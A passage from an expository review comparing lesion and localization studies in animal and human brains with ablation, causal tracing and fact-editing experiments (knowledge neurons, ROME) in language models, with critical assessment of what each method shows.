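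Results from the lever task are harder to generalize to other skills. In *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement*, Guo, Graves and colleagues (2015) trained mice to reach for a food pellet. Silencing the cortex with light interfered with both starting and completing the reach. They point out that the lever task requires precise timing, while their mice had to aim at an exact position. Kawai and colleagues' lesions affected only one rat, which had also used unusually precise movements towards the lever.

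Guo and colleagues silenced the cortex abruptly, so their mice might have suffered the same kind of remote disturbance as the finches. But Kawai (2014), in *The role of motor cortex in the acquisition and production of learned motor sequences*, found that permanent lesions of the motor cortex also impaired rats trained to move a joystick with spatial precision.

The effect of a lesion can depend as much on what else an animal has learned as on the movement itself. In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution depends on demands for flexibility*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) trained rats to press three levers in a set order. Six rats practised one sequence until it was automatic. After lesions to the motor cortex on both sides, five returned to their previous level within days. The sixth, which did not, had always reached the levers in a contorted posture that may have required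 finer control.

Seven other rats also practised one fixed sequence, but in separate sessions they followed lights that signalled different sequences. After the same lesions, their performance on the signalled sequences fell to about chance (one in 12) and had not returned to its earlier level a month later. They also lost the fixed sequence, though before surgery they had performed it as accurately as the first group and with similar movements.

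Mizes and colleagues propose that circuits below the cortex can learn to follow one movement with another only if the order is always the same. If the left lever sometimes leads to the centre and sometimes to the right, these circuits need information from the motor cortex to select the next movement. A simulated network with a cortical and a subcortical part behaved in the same way. It relied less and less on the cortical part when trained on one sequence alone, but not when it was also trained on signalled sequences. Two animals can therefore behave alike while depending on different parts of the brain, so observing the behaviour alone cannot show where it is stored.

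The motor cortex also seems to matter when something unexpected happens. In Lopes and colleagues' experiment, rats without a motor cortex crossed an obstacle course about as well as rats with one, until obstacles suddenly collapsed under them. In *Dynamic engagement of the motor cortex in controlling movement*, Dragoi, Loschinskey and colleagues (2026) found that the motor cortex of mice can abruptly become more or less involved during a movement that looks continuous. It stays involved while the outcome is uncertain, and its involvement fades once the outcome becomes predictable.

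The effects of cortical lesions also differ between species. In 1881 the physiologist Goltz showed a London congress a dog that walked and avoided obstacles despite large lesions of the cortex. His rival David Ferrier showed a monkey paralysed on one side by a much smaller lesion of the motor cortex. Human patients often remain weak or partly paralysed after damage to the motor cortex.

Monkeys can recover much of their movement after losing part of the cortex that controls it, and two older studies reviewed by Lopes and colleagues tried to find out how. Leyton and Sherrington removed the whole area for an arm and, once the monkeys had recovered, removed the neighbouring cortex. This caused no new impairment, so they could not tell what had taken over. Glees and Cole removed only small areas, such as the one for the thumb. After the monkeys had recovered, electrically stimulating the surrounding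 cortex moved the affected fingers, and removing that cortex brought the impairment back. This is some of the best evidence of migration after damage, because it identifies the tissue that supported the recovered movement. However, the surrounding cortex may already have contributed to the movement before the first operation, in which case it was a backup and did not have to learn anything new.

### Recovery after two months

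Finches can also recover from damage to HVC itself, though much more slowly. Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, used a virus to deliver a toxin to some of HVC's inhibitory neurons, which normally restrain their neighbours. The toxin permanently stopped these cells from sending signals. The birds' songs began to deteriorate after two to five days, and by the tenth day they did not resemble the originals at all. Their structure began to return only after 40 to 50 days, so the loss would have seemed permanent in an experiment that ended after a month. By about day 70, the songs were very similar to the originals.

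Some of the abnormal activity disappeared as the song recovered. Large voltage swings at night were almost four times their normal size on day five, and their frequency was back to normal by about day 50. But on day 70, HVC neurons still fired less at night than those of untreated birds, while neurons in the next area along the song pathway fired more. Slow oscillations in HVC remained unusually strong.

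Torok and colleagues conclude that the circuit had settled into a new state that could produce the old song. In that case, part of the compensation happened within HVC, using the remaining cells. The evidence for a new state is incomplete because the lasting abnormalities were recorded at night, when the birds were not singing. HVC's activity during song might have returned to normal, as it did after the loss of Nif. The researchers also never directly confirmed the toxin's effect on the inhibitory neurons, according to a published review of *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits*, a version of the same work. It is therefore uncertain how much inhibition the birds had lost and had to compensate for.

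## Aphasia in stroke patients and in damaged language models

Aphasia is a language impairment caused by brain damage, usually a stroke. It is some of the strongest evidence for localization, because a patient can lose nearly all speech for decades and keep many other abilities. Researchers have recently looked for the same pattern in language models by removing the parts that respond most to language and by scoring damaged models on adapted clinical tests.

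### Broca's two patients

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined a dying patient named Leborgne, who could say only the syllable "tan". According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*, Leborgne had suddenly lost his speech at about 30 and spent the next 21 years in hospital. After he died, Broca found damage on the surface of the left frontal lobe. A few months later he found damage in roughly the same place in the brain of Lelong, an 84-year-old man who could say only five words after a stroke. Broca concluded that a fold low on the side of the frontal lobe seemed indispensable for speech. Neurologists now call the rear part of that fold Broca's area.

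Broca kept both brains whole in alcohol, so he saw little beneath the surface. Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues (2007), in *Paul Broca's historic cases*, scanned the brains with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Leborgne's damage ran deep into the left hemisphere and had destroyed his insula, an area of cortex hidden beneath the surface, and the full length of the superior longitudinal fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that connects the front and back of the brain. On the surface, the worst damage was in front of what is now Broca's area. Lelong's stroke had spared the front part of Broca's area, but he too had damage to the fibre bundle.

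Broca reasoned that Leborgne's illness began where the visible damage was worst, so damage there had caused his loss of speech. But Dronkers and colleagues note that people with damage only to Broca's area tend to be mute or distort their speech for a few weeks and then recover. Lasting aphasia follows larger lesions that also affect the surrounding cortex and the fibres beneath it. Broca was right that damage in this part of the left hemisphere can abolish speech, but he attributed the loss to too small an area. People may recover quickly from smaller lesions because diaschisis wears off or because another region takes over.

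### Double dissociation

A patient who loses one ability and keeps another, as H.M. did, shows a single dissociation. Two patients with opposite losses show a *double dissociation*, as in these invented scores out of 100:

| | Naming pictures | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 30 | 90 |
| Patient 2 | 90 | 30 |

Patient 1's scores alone don't show that naming and arithmetic depend on different things, because naming might be the harder task, which any damage would affect first. Patient 2's scores rule this out. If both tasks depended on one shared resource, and having more of it never made anyone worse, patient 1 would need to have more of it left than patient 2 to score higher in arithmetic, but less of it to score lower in naming. Both can't be true, so if the two patients were similar before their injuries, the tasks must depend on at least two things that damage can affect separately.

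Those two things need not be separate modules or lie in separate places. The cognitive scientist Chater argues that double dissociation cannot serve as a general rule for discovering modules, although even a single dissociation can be useful if it rules out a whole class of theories. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and concludes that double dissociations typically fail to reveal a system's modules. Damage can also produce opposite deficits in a network without separate modules, as in a 1993 simulation by Plaut and Shallice that Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) cite in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*.

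*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of people with damage confined to the brain's language areas. These people had significantly impaired language but could still do arithmetic, reason, and work out what other people believe. This is good evidence that the damaged areas are specific to language, since a general loss of mental capacity would have affected the other abilities too.

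### Mapping the lesions of many patients

Broca had to infer a location from two brains. Researchers now use *lesion-symptom mapping*, which relates brain damage to test scores across many patients. They mark each patient's lesion on a brain scan. In the simplest version, they then compare the scores of patients with and without damage in each small cube of tissue. Multivariate versions predict a score from the whole pattern of damage.

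*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies, from 2017 and 2018, in which lesion location accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the severity of chronic aphasia. This corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.77 between predicted and actual severity. If all parts of the cortex were interchangeable, location should not improve the prediction once the size of the lesion is known.

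But a complete map of a lesion also shows its size, and larger lesions usually cause more severe aphasia, so part of the 60% may be due to size. Thye and Mirman (2018), in *Relative contributions of lesion location and lesion size*, tried to separate the effects of location and size in 128 patients. They describe predicting language deficits from lesion location as "a substantial challenge".

Strokes also damage the brain in a limited number of patterns. Zhao, Halai and Lambon Ralph (2020), in *Evaluating the granularity and statistical structure of lesions and behaviour*, found that the lesions of 70 patients fell into 17 clusters that largely followed the branches of one artery. Regions with the same blood supply tend to die together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. Suppose only region X is needed for naming. In a group of 100 patients, 45 have lost both X and its neighbour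 Y, five have lost only X, five only Y, and 45 neither. Naming fails in 90% of the patients with damage to Y and in 10% of those without it, so Y looks nearly as important as X. It is similarly hard to tell from a sparse probe which neurons matter when their activations rise and fall together.

*Comparing the brain–behaviour relationship in acute and chronic stroke aphasia* mapped lesions in 63 people soon after a stroke and in 109 others later, and found similar but not identical regions. This suggests that much of the tissue that matters early still matters later. However, the later group included only people with aphasia, so it left out anyone who had fully recovered, and another region is most likely to have taken over the damaged region's role in those people.

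The predictors of recovery are clearer than the regions that support it. *Structural correlates of aphasia severity, cognitive impairment, and outcome after stroke* lists the initial severity of the aphasia, the lesion's size and location, and the patient's executive functions, such as planning and control, as predictors. The regions usually proposed to support recovery are surviving tissue around the lesion, the matching regions of the right hemisphere, and regions that serve general attention and control. The influence of executive functions fits the last of these, but confirming any of them would take a test like Glees and Cole's in monkeys, in which disrupting the region brings the impairment back.

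### A language localizer for models

Neuroscientists find a person's language regions with a *localizer*, a short task that compares brain activity when the person reads sentences and when they read lists of non-words. AlKhamissi and colleagues made the same comparison in 18 language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND".

Their units are single positions in the residual stream, recorded after every layer, rather than neurons in the sense used so far. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers with 4,096 positions each, so it has 131,072 units. For each unit, the researchers calculated how reliably the absolute value of its activation was larger for sentences than for non-words. They called the most selective units, usually the top 1%, the model's language network.

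They then set these units to zero in ten of the models and gave those models two tests of grammar and one of broader language understanding. For comparison, they zeroed equal numbers of randomly chosen units, three times per model. The average scores across the ten models and three tests were as follows.

| Share of units set to zero | Language-selective units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
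| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" after its language-selective units were removed. It still produced "jumps over the lazy dog" when an equal number of random units were removed instead. On one of the grammar tests, where guessing would score 50, six of the ten models scored between 49 and 56 after losing 1% of their units. No intervention on the hallucination neurons had an effect this large and consistent.

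Localizers for other abilities worked less well. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units selective for demanding arithmetic and for reasoning about other people's beliefs. They found specialized groups for arithmetic in only three of ten models, and for reasoning about beliefs in only four. In one small Qwen model, zeroing the arithmetic units lowered the score on a mathematics test from 48.8 to 39.8, but zeroing random units lowered it to 39.4.

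A double dissociation is also hard to obtain with this method. Stroke patients can show what they know without using words, but, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge, a model without its language-selective units cannot understand a question on any subject, so nobody can test whether its other abilities survive.

### Outlier units

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) give two reasons why the selected units may not be a language network. First, zeroing a unit can disrupt a model whatever the unit does. Second, a few *outlier* units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A method that looks for differences in activation is likely to select these outliers, and models depend on them so heavily that storing their values less precisely can severely damage the model. Removing them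 would then impair language as part of a general loss of ability.

The objection is stronger for the damage than for the selection of units. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units with Welch's *t*-test, which divides the difference between two averages by a measure of how much the values vary. A unit that averages 2 on sentences and 1 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 1, gets a *t* of about 11 with 240 items of each kind. A unit that averages 40 and 20, with a standard deviation of 20, gets the same *t*. So a unit isn't selected just because its activations are large. But if both units are selected, zeroing the second changes the residual stream 20 times as much as zeroing the first, so a few outliers among the selected units could cause most of the harm.

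The comparison with random units does not rule out outliers as the cause, because AlKhamissi and colleagues drew the random units only from those they had not selected. If the localizer had selected all the outliers, the random groups could not have contained any. Zeroing 46 selected units in Gemma 2B cut its average score from 69.7 to 45.4, which could mean either that the language network is very compact or that the model depends on a few outliers among those units. A better control would be to zero units that have equally large activations but do not distinguish sentences from non-words. The experiment should also be repeated with average values in place of zero. AlKhamissi and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

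The same doubt applies to *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025). Disabling 1.1% of a model's neurons, selected for their link to grammatical categories, changed the category of the predicted next word in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% for random neurons. This could be a specific grammatical fault, but a generally broken model would also change the category.

### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

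Hanna and colleagues prefer to look for *circuits*. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that can do a task with little help from the rest of the model. To test one on subject–verb agreement, they give the model "The keys on the cabinet", but replace the values of everything outside the circuit with those from "The key on the cabinet". If the circuit contains what the task needs, the model will still give "are" a higher probability than "is". They scale performance so that 0 is the model with all its values replaced and 1 is the model running normally, and they look for the smallest circuit that reaches 0.85.

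They did this in five models, using formal and functional tasks. Formal tasks, such as agreement or forming the plural of an invented word, test whether language is correct. Functional tasks, such as naming a country's capital or keeping track of which object is in which box, use language for something else. In the human brain, formal tasks rely on the language network and functional tasks rely largely on other regions.

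The circuits provided little support for a single language network. The median overlap in connections, on the measure used earlier for hallucination neurons, was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Every circuit included all the feed-forward layers, so heavy damage to those layers should impair almost any task.

Formal and functional circuits were more separate in what they could do. When Hanna and colleagues ran one task's circuit on another task, formal circuits typically recovered 11% of the model's performance on other formal tasks, and functional circuits recovered 14% on other functional tasks. Circuits recovered only 1% and 5% on tasks of the other kind. These percentages are small, but the two kinds of task separated more clearly when the researchers built circuits out of whole components or single units.

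Units' responses to language suggest more sharing than the circuits do. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used a localizer like that of AlKhamissi and colleagues to compare grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, and found that different kinds of agreement activate the same units. But a unit may respond to every grammatical error without helping the model avoid each one.

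### Chinese neurons and English neurons

Two languages in one model offer a fairer test of double dissociation, because a model that loses one may still understand the other. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports the effects of ablating Chinese-selective and English-selective neurons in 17 models. Ablating the Chinese-selective neurons harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but ablating the English-selective ones had no reliably selective effect in 12 of the 17.

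A combined statistical test was nevertheless significant in all 17. The test adds the two selective effects together, so one large effect can be enough to make it significant. If the Chinese ablation raises a model's error on Chinese by 2.0 more than on English, and the English ablation raises its error on English by only 0.1 more than on Chinese, the sum is 2.1, although the second half of the double dissociation is almost absent. The difference between the languages also reversed when the researchers used another measure of neuron importance. The firmest conclusion is that most models have some neurons that matter more for one language than for another, but which language shows this, and how clearly, depends on the method.

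### Scoring damaged models like patients

Two of the best-known types of aphasia are Broca's, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's, in which it is fluent but makes little sense. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) and *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) report that damaging selected components of a language model can produce both. In the second study, targeted damage led to more systematically aphasia-like results than random damage of the same size.

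Roll and colleagues examined the resemblance symptom by symptom in five models with about a billion parameters each. Each lesion set a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero, or all of them. The matrix was either one of the four in the attention mechanism or one of the three in the feed-forward part. Replacing the weights with their average gave similar results, so the choice of zero does not explain the findings.

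The damaged models answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, a written test adapted from a clinical one, which covers connected text, comprehension of words and sentences, and repetition. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked each answer for the presence or absence of 21 symptoms. It also scored 6,000 samples of human speech from a database called AphasiaBank, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia. Roll and colleagues compared people and models on 19 of the symptoms, including these:

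| Symptom | Human samples | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

The model figures include undamaged models and many lesions that had little effect, which partly explains the low rates of the first three symptoms but cannot explain why the models repeated themselves four times as often as the people did. The researchers had the models always choose the most likely next word, which encourages repetition. The symptoms also combined differently in the models than in people. Human experts labelled 306 human samples and 255 model samples, and found that 50 of the human samples fitted a classical type of aphasia, while none of the model samples did.

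The effects of some lesions resembled one type of aphasia more than another, as earlier studies had reported, but Roll and colleagues consider the differences far larger than the similarities. They conclude that human symptoms reflect the particular organization of the human brain, and would not appear in every damaged language system. The evidence supports the second claim better than the first, because the patients and models also differed in other ways, any of which might have changed the symptoms. Strokes destroy all the tissue in one area, whereas these lesions removed scattered weights from one matrix, and people learn language through speech as well as text.

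The study also found only modest specialization within the models. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after feed-forward damage and in 56.8% after attention damage. The mix of symptoms differed slightly but reliably between the two. Damage in the last third of the layers had almost no effect. In a model with 7 billion parameters, removing a component from a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, so the researchers had to damage several layers at once.

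### Lesions that fit one answer

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more targeted search in 11 models. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish types of aphasia from ordinary speech and from the gibberish that broken models produce. They then removed attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, until a model's retelling of Cinderella or its instructions for making a sandwich resembled the intended type of aphasia. The search succeeded for Broca's aphasia in 15 of 22 attempts and for Wernicke's in 17.

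On new prompts, only one of 184 scored answers showed the intended type of aphasia, so these lesions are not strong evidence that different parts of a model support grammar and meaning. The damaged models still had trouble with language, typically getting four of 15 short questions right compared with 8.5 before the damage. The search had kept whichever heads produced the right symptoms in one answer, so it seems to have fitted that answer rather than found heads that consistently support grammar or meaning. For a given model and story, the lesions for the two types also shared about half their heads.

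Steering worked better. The researchers subtracted a model's average activations on healthy speakers' transcripts from its average on patients' transcripts, and added the difference to an undamaged model while it wrote. On new prompts, at least one of two experts recognized the intended type of aphasia in 65% of the non-gibberish answers steered towards Broca's and 63% of those steered towards Wernicke's. A model may therefore represent the difference between the two types as a direction across many units, even if no separate group of heads is responsible for either.

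### Stroke data as a check on models

Fridriksson and colleagues propose using stroke patients to check claims about which parts of a model matter for language. They used a database of 410 patients, about 200 of whom had suitable records for each task, to fit a statistical model that predicts where a patient's brain is damaged from the kinds of errors the patient makes. They then disrupted layers of a 13-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, gave it the same picture-naming and sentence-completion tests, and used its errors to predict a "lesion" in a human brain.

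They checked each prediction against the actual lesions of the five patients whose errors were most like the model's. The prediction matched these lesions better than those of five random patients in 67% of the picture-naming conditions and 68.3% of the sentence-completion conditions.

This test is easier to pass than it seems, because the predicted lesion and the choice of the five patients both depend only on the list of errors. If errors predict lesions in people, a made-up list should often pass too, provided it resembles some patients' errors. The result shows that disrupted models can make errors within the human range, but it does not link the disrupted layer to a brain region, and Fridriksson and colleagues do not claim that the two work in the same way. A stricter test would predict, before anyone disrupts a layer, which errors the model should make on a task that was not used to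 choose that layer.

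## Editing facts and truthfulness at chosen places in a model

Removing a component can show that a behaviour depends on it. In editing, researchers instead change some of a model's weights so that it gives a particular new answer, for instance that the Space Needle is in Paris. If they changed weights in only one place and the model's other knowledge survived, they might infer that the old answer was stored there. Two influential studies of factual knowledge relied partly on this reasoning. Later experiments tested it by making similar edits in other places.

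### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind single facts in BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. It has 12 feed-forward layers of 3,072 neurons each. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they gave every neuron a score for its contribution to the probability of "Dublin":

score = *ā* × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *P*′(*αā*) d*α*

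Here *ā* is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and *P*′(*αā*) is the rate at which the probability of the right answer rises with the activation when the activation is *α* times its normal value. The researchers approximated the integral in 20 steps. Since the formula varies only one neuron, it equals *P*(*ā*) − *P*(0), the probability lost when that neuron alone is set to zero. If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.60 normally and 0.52 with the neuron set to zero, the score is 0.08.

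Any prompt also activates neurons that deal with grammar or with particular words. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues used about nine wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them. They found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. But they had adjusted the filter for each relation (such as "capital of") until the average was between two and five, so the number is small largely because of the method.

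Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for their high activations had almost no effect. A 29% fall would take a probability of 0.60 to 0.43, so the right answer may well still rank first. The test also partly repeats the selection, because the neurons were chosen by a score that already measures how much probability is lost without them. The neurons were also fairly specific, which is more telling. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts about different relations shared 0.09.

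To change a fact, Dai and colleagues altered the writing weights of its neurons, subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer then came first in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons. But an altered neuron pushes the model towards the new answer only when it is active, and a random neuron is likely to be nearly inactive on any given prompt, so altering it could have little effect wherever the fact was stored. Neurons with equally high activations would have been a fairer comparison, and the researchers had such a group from the earlier test but did not use it here.

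In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the scoring method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 prompts about different facts. Eight neurons each ranked among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by eight percentage points. If these neurons stored the fact, the probability should have fallen. Balogh concludes that they adjust predictions that reach them from elsewhere in the model, and that the scoring method confuses influence with storage. By the formula above, removing any single neuron with a positive score lowers the probability, so either the neurons' effects do not simply add together or some of the top 20 had negative scores. The finding concerns one layer of a small model, and Balogh leaves open whether it applies to BERT.

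### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for whole layers instead of single neurons. Their method, *causal tracing*, runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers record its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
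3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back the clean state at one token and one layer.

The tracing effect is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.90 to 0.01, and restoring one state raises it to 0.31, that state has an effect of 0.30.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of feed-forward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the output of attention.

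A restored state may only carry what earlier layers computed. To test this, Meng and colleagues kept the feed-forward layers at the subject's last token in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, but keeping attention corrupted did not have this effect. This is good evidence that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model help recall facts.

To test whether those layers also store facts, Meng and colleagues invented *rank-one model editing*, or ROME. They treat a feed-forward layer as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key *k* is the list of the layer's activations at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over 50 short random introductions. The matrix *W* holds the writing weights, so the layer's output is *Wk*. The researchers first search for an output *v* that would make the model answer "Paris". They then change the weights as follows:

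*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* + *Λ*(*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*)<sup>T</sup>, where *Λ* = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*)<sup>T</sup>*k*)

The difference *v* − *Wk* is the gap between the desired output and the current one. The matrix *C* summarizes which activations tend to occur together in ordinary text, and its inverse directs the change towards patterns that are rare there. After the edit, the key *k* produces exactly *v*, and the outputs for other keys change as little as possible. Suppose a layer has two neurons, *C* has no effect, and *k* is (2, 0). The edit then adds half the gap to the first neuron's writing weights and doesn't change the second neuron's. An activation of 2 now adds the whole gap to the output, but the edit also changes the output for any other subject that activates the first neuron.

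In a test of 7,500 false facts, ROME made the new answer more probable than the true one almost every time on the original prompt and 96.4% of the time when the prompt was reworded. On the original prompt, the new answer was more probable 28.7% of the time after editing knowledge neurons and 22.2% of the time in the unedited model. ROME left the model's answers about similar subjects nearly as accurate as before. Its edits carried over best to new wordings when Meng and colleagues made them in the middle layers, where the tracing effects had been large. They took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

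But they also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If that is right, a successful edit shows only that a layer can hold a fact, and the original fact may have been stored in another layer.

### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues had compared the average tracing effect in each layer with the average success of edits there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Researchers usually edit GPT-J at layer 6 or nearby, but many of these facts had their largest tracing effects elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits at layer 6 should work best for the facts with their largest tracing effects there.

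Edits did not work better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in success they could predict from the choice of layer and from the tracing effect.

| Used to predict the success of an edit | Variance explained |
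|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, tracing explains another tenth of a percentage point of the variation in edit success, but there was little left to explain. Success is the share of the possible rise in the new answer's probability that the edit achieves, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.9 counts as 0.7/0.8, or 88%. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer probably predicts success so well mainly because edits to the last layer fail.

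Hase and colleagues' other experiments are less open to this objection. They tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and two other kinds of edit, using three editing methods besides ROME. In these experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left far more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the task imitated causal tracing, by training the model to give the right answer while noise hid the subject. Even so, always editing an early or middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

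Newer studies have found closer agreement between tracing and editing in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that write by filling in masked words. Across layers, tracing effects and editing success correlated at 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects.

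These results compare layers rather than individual facts, so they are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Suppose edits work best in layer 8 for every fact, and tracing effects also peak there on average. The two averages will agree closely, even if the tracing result for a fact about the Space Needle doesn't predict how easily that fact can be edited. Tracing can find a region that matters for recall in general, as it did for Meng and colleagues, but it has not been shown to find where a particular fact is stored.

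Research on *unlearning*, which tries to make a model forget something, has also produced conflicting results. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, describes controlled experiments in which changing random regions worked as well as changing those picked by a localization method. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) found the opposite when removing knowledge of particular identities from models that handle images and text. Updating the feed-forward layers with the largest tracing effects removed much of the target knowledge and left most other knowledge intact. Updating random layers removed the target knowledge only by badly damaging other knowledge too. However, attention also had a strong tracing peak, and updating it removed almost nothing, so a large tracing effect was not enough to identify a good place to edit.

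*LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one localization method against locations chosen by another measures only whether the two agree, not whether either is right. To test whether a method finds the right locations, researchers need a model in which they already know where the information is.

### Edits that work for one wording

If an edit replaces a stored fact, the model should give the new fact however someone asks about it. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, put both kinds of edit through harder tests than their inventors had used.

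They first applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar and found one neuron in BERT for plural words such as "these" and another for singular words such as "this". Setting the plural neuron to zero made "these", "several" and other plural words less probable, but also "scattered", which can describe a singular noun but usually accompanies a plural one. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

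The effects on probability rarely changed the model's choice. In the most affected of four grammar tests, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that the neurons are rich in information but that the rest of the model determines the final choice.

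ROME nearly always changed the answer to the original prompt, but often did not change the answers to related prompts. After an edit that moved Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". It still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa", and that Rome is the capital of Italy. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. In larger tests on GPT-2 XL and a Llama model, edits succeeded much less often on reversed relations and synonyms than on the original prompts.

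The formula for ROME suggests why. The edit attaches a new output to the activations that "toothache" produces, so if "tooth pain" produces different activations, most of the change does not apply to it.

Niu and colleagues conclude from these failures that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use, which they decline to call knowledge. Earlier work by Meng and colleagues suggests a milder explanation for the failure on reversed relations. They noted that their edits work in one direction only, and they think a model stores "the Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". If so, the edit may have changed one and missed the other, but what people would regard as one fact would then be stored in at least two places in the model.

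Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, found that even rewording a question can change which neurons the methods select. For each fact, they identified the knowledge neurons separately for every wording, then divided the number found for more than one wording by the number found for any wording. With three different methods of finding the neurons, 77% of facts in Llama 3 8B fell below their threshold for consistency, compared with 55% in Llama 2 7B and 42% in GPT-2.

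Low scores on this measure can be misleading, because a fact can score low even when one neuron is common to every wording. If eight wordings each yield four neurons, one common to all eight and three found for no other wording, the score is 1/25, or 0.04, which is about the average for the inconsistent facts.

When Chen and colleagues erased the neurons found for one wording in Llama 3, the effect carried over to other wordings with a score of only 0.04 for inconsistent facts, compared with 0.30 for consistent ones. A neuron essential to every wording would have produced a higher score, so the result helps to rule out such a neuron. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but also doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons for inconsistent facts are specific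 to a question rather than a fact, and that attention selects which ones to use.

Causal tracing is sensitive to wording too. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring these methods, used three different sentences to trace the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and got layers 16, 12 and 20. These few examples show that a single trace is a poor basis for choosing one layer, though they don't show how common the problem is.

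### Truthfulness in sixteen attention heads

An edit can fail because the behaviour is stored elsewhere or because the edit itself is poor. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, therefore looked for the best possible edit at each place before comparing places. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca 7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

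Wang and Veitch began by repeating an existing method called inference-time intervention. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. They gave the model questions with true and false answers attached, and trained a separate probe on each attention head to tell the two kinds of answer apart. They kept the 16 heads whose probes were most accurate. This resembles the way Gao and colleagues chose the H-Neurons, except that each head had its own probe.

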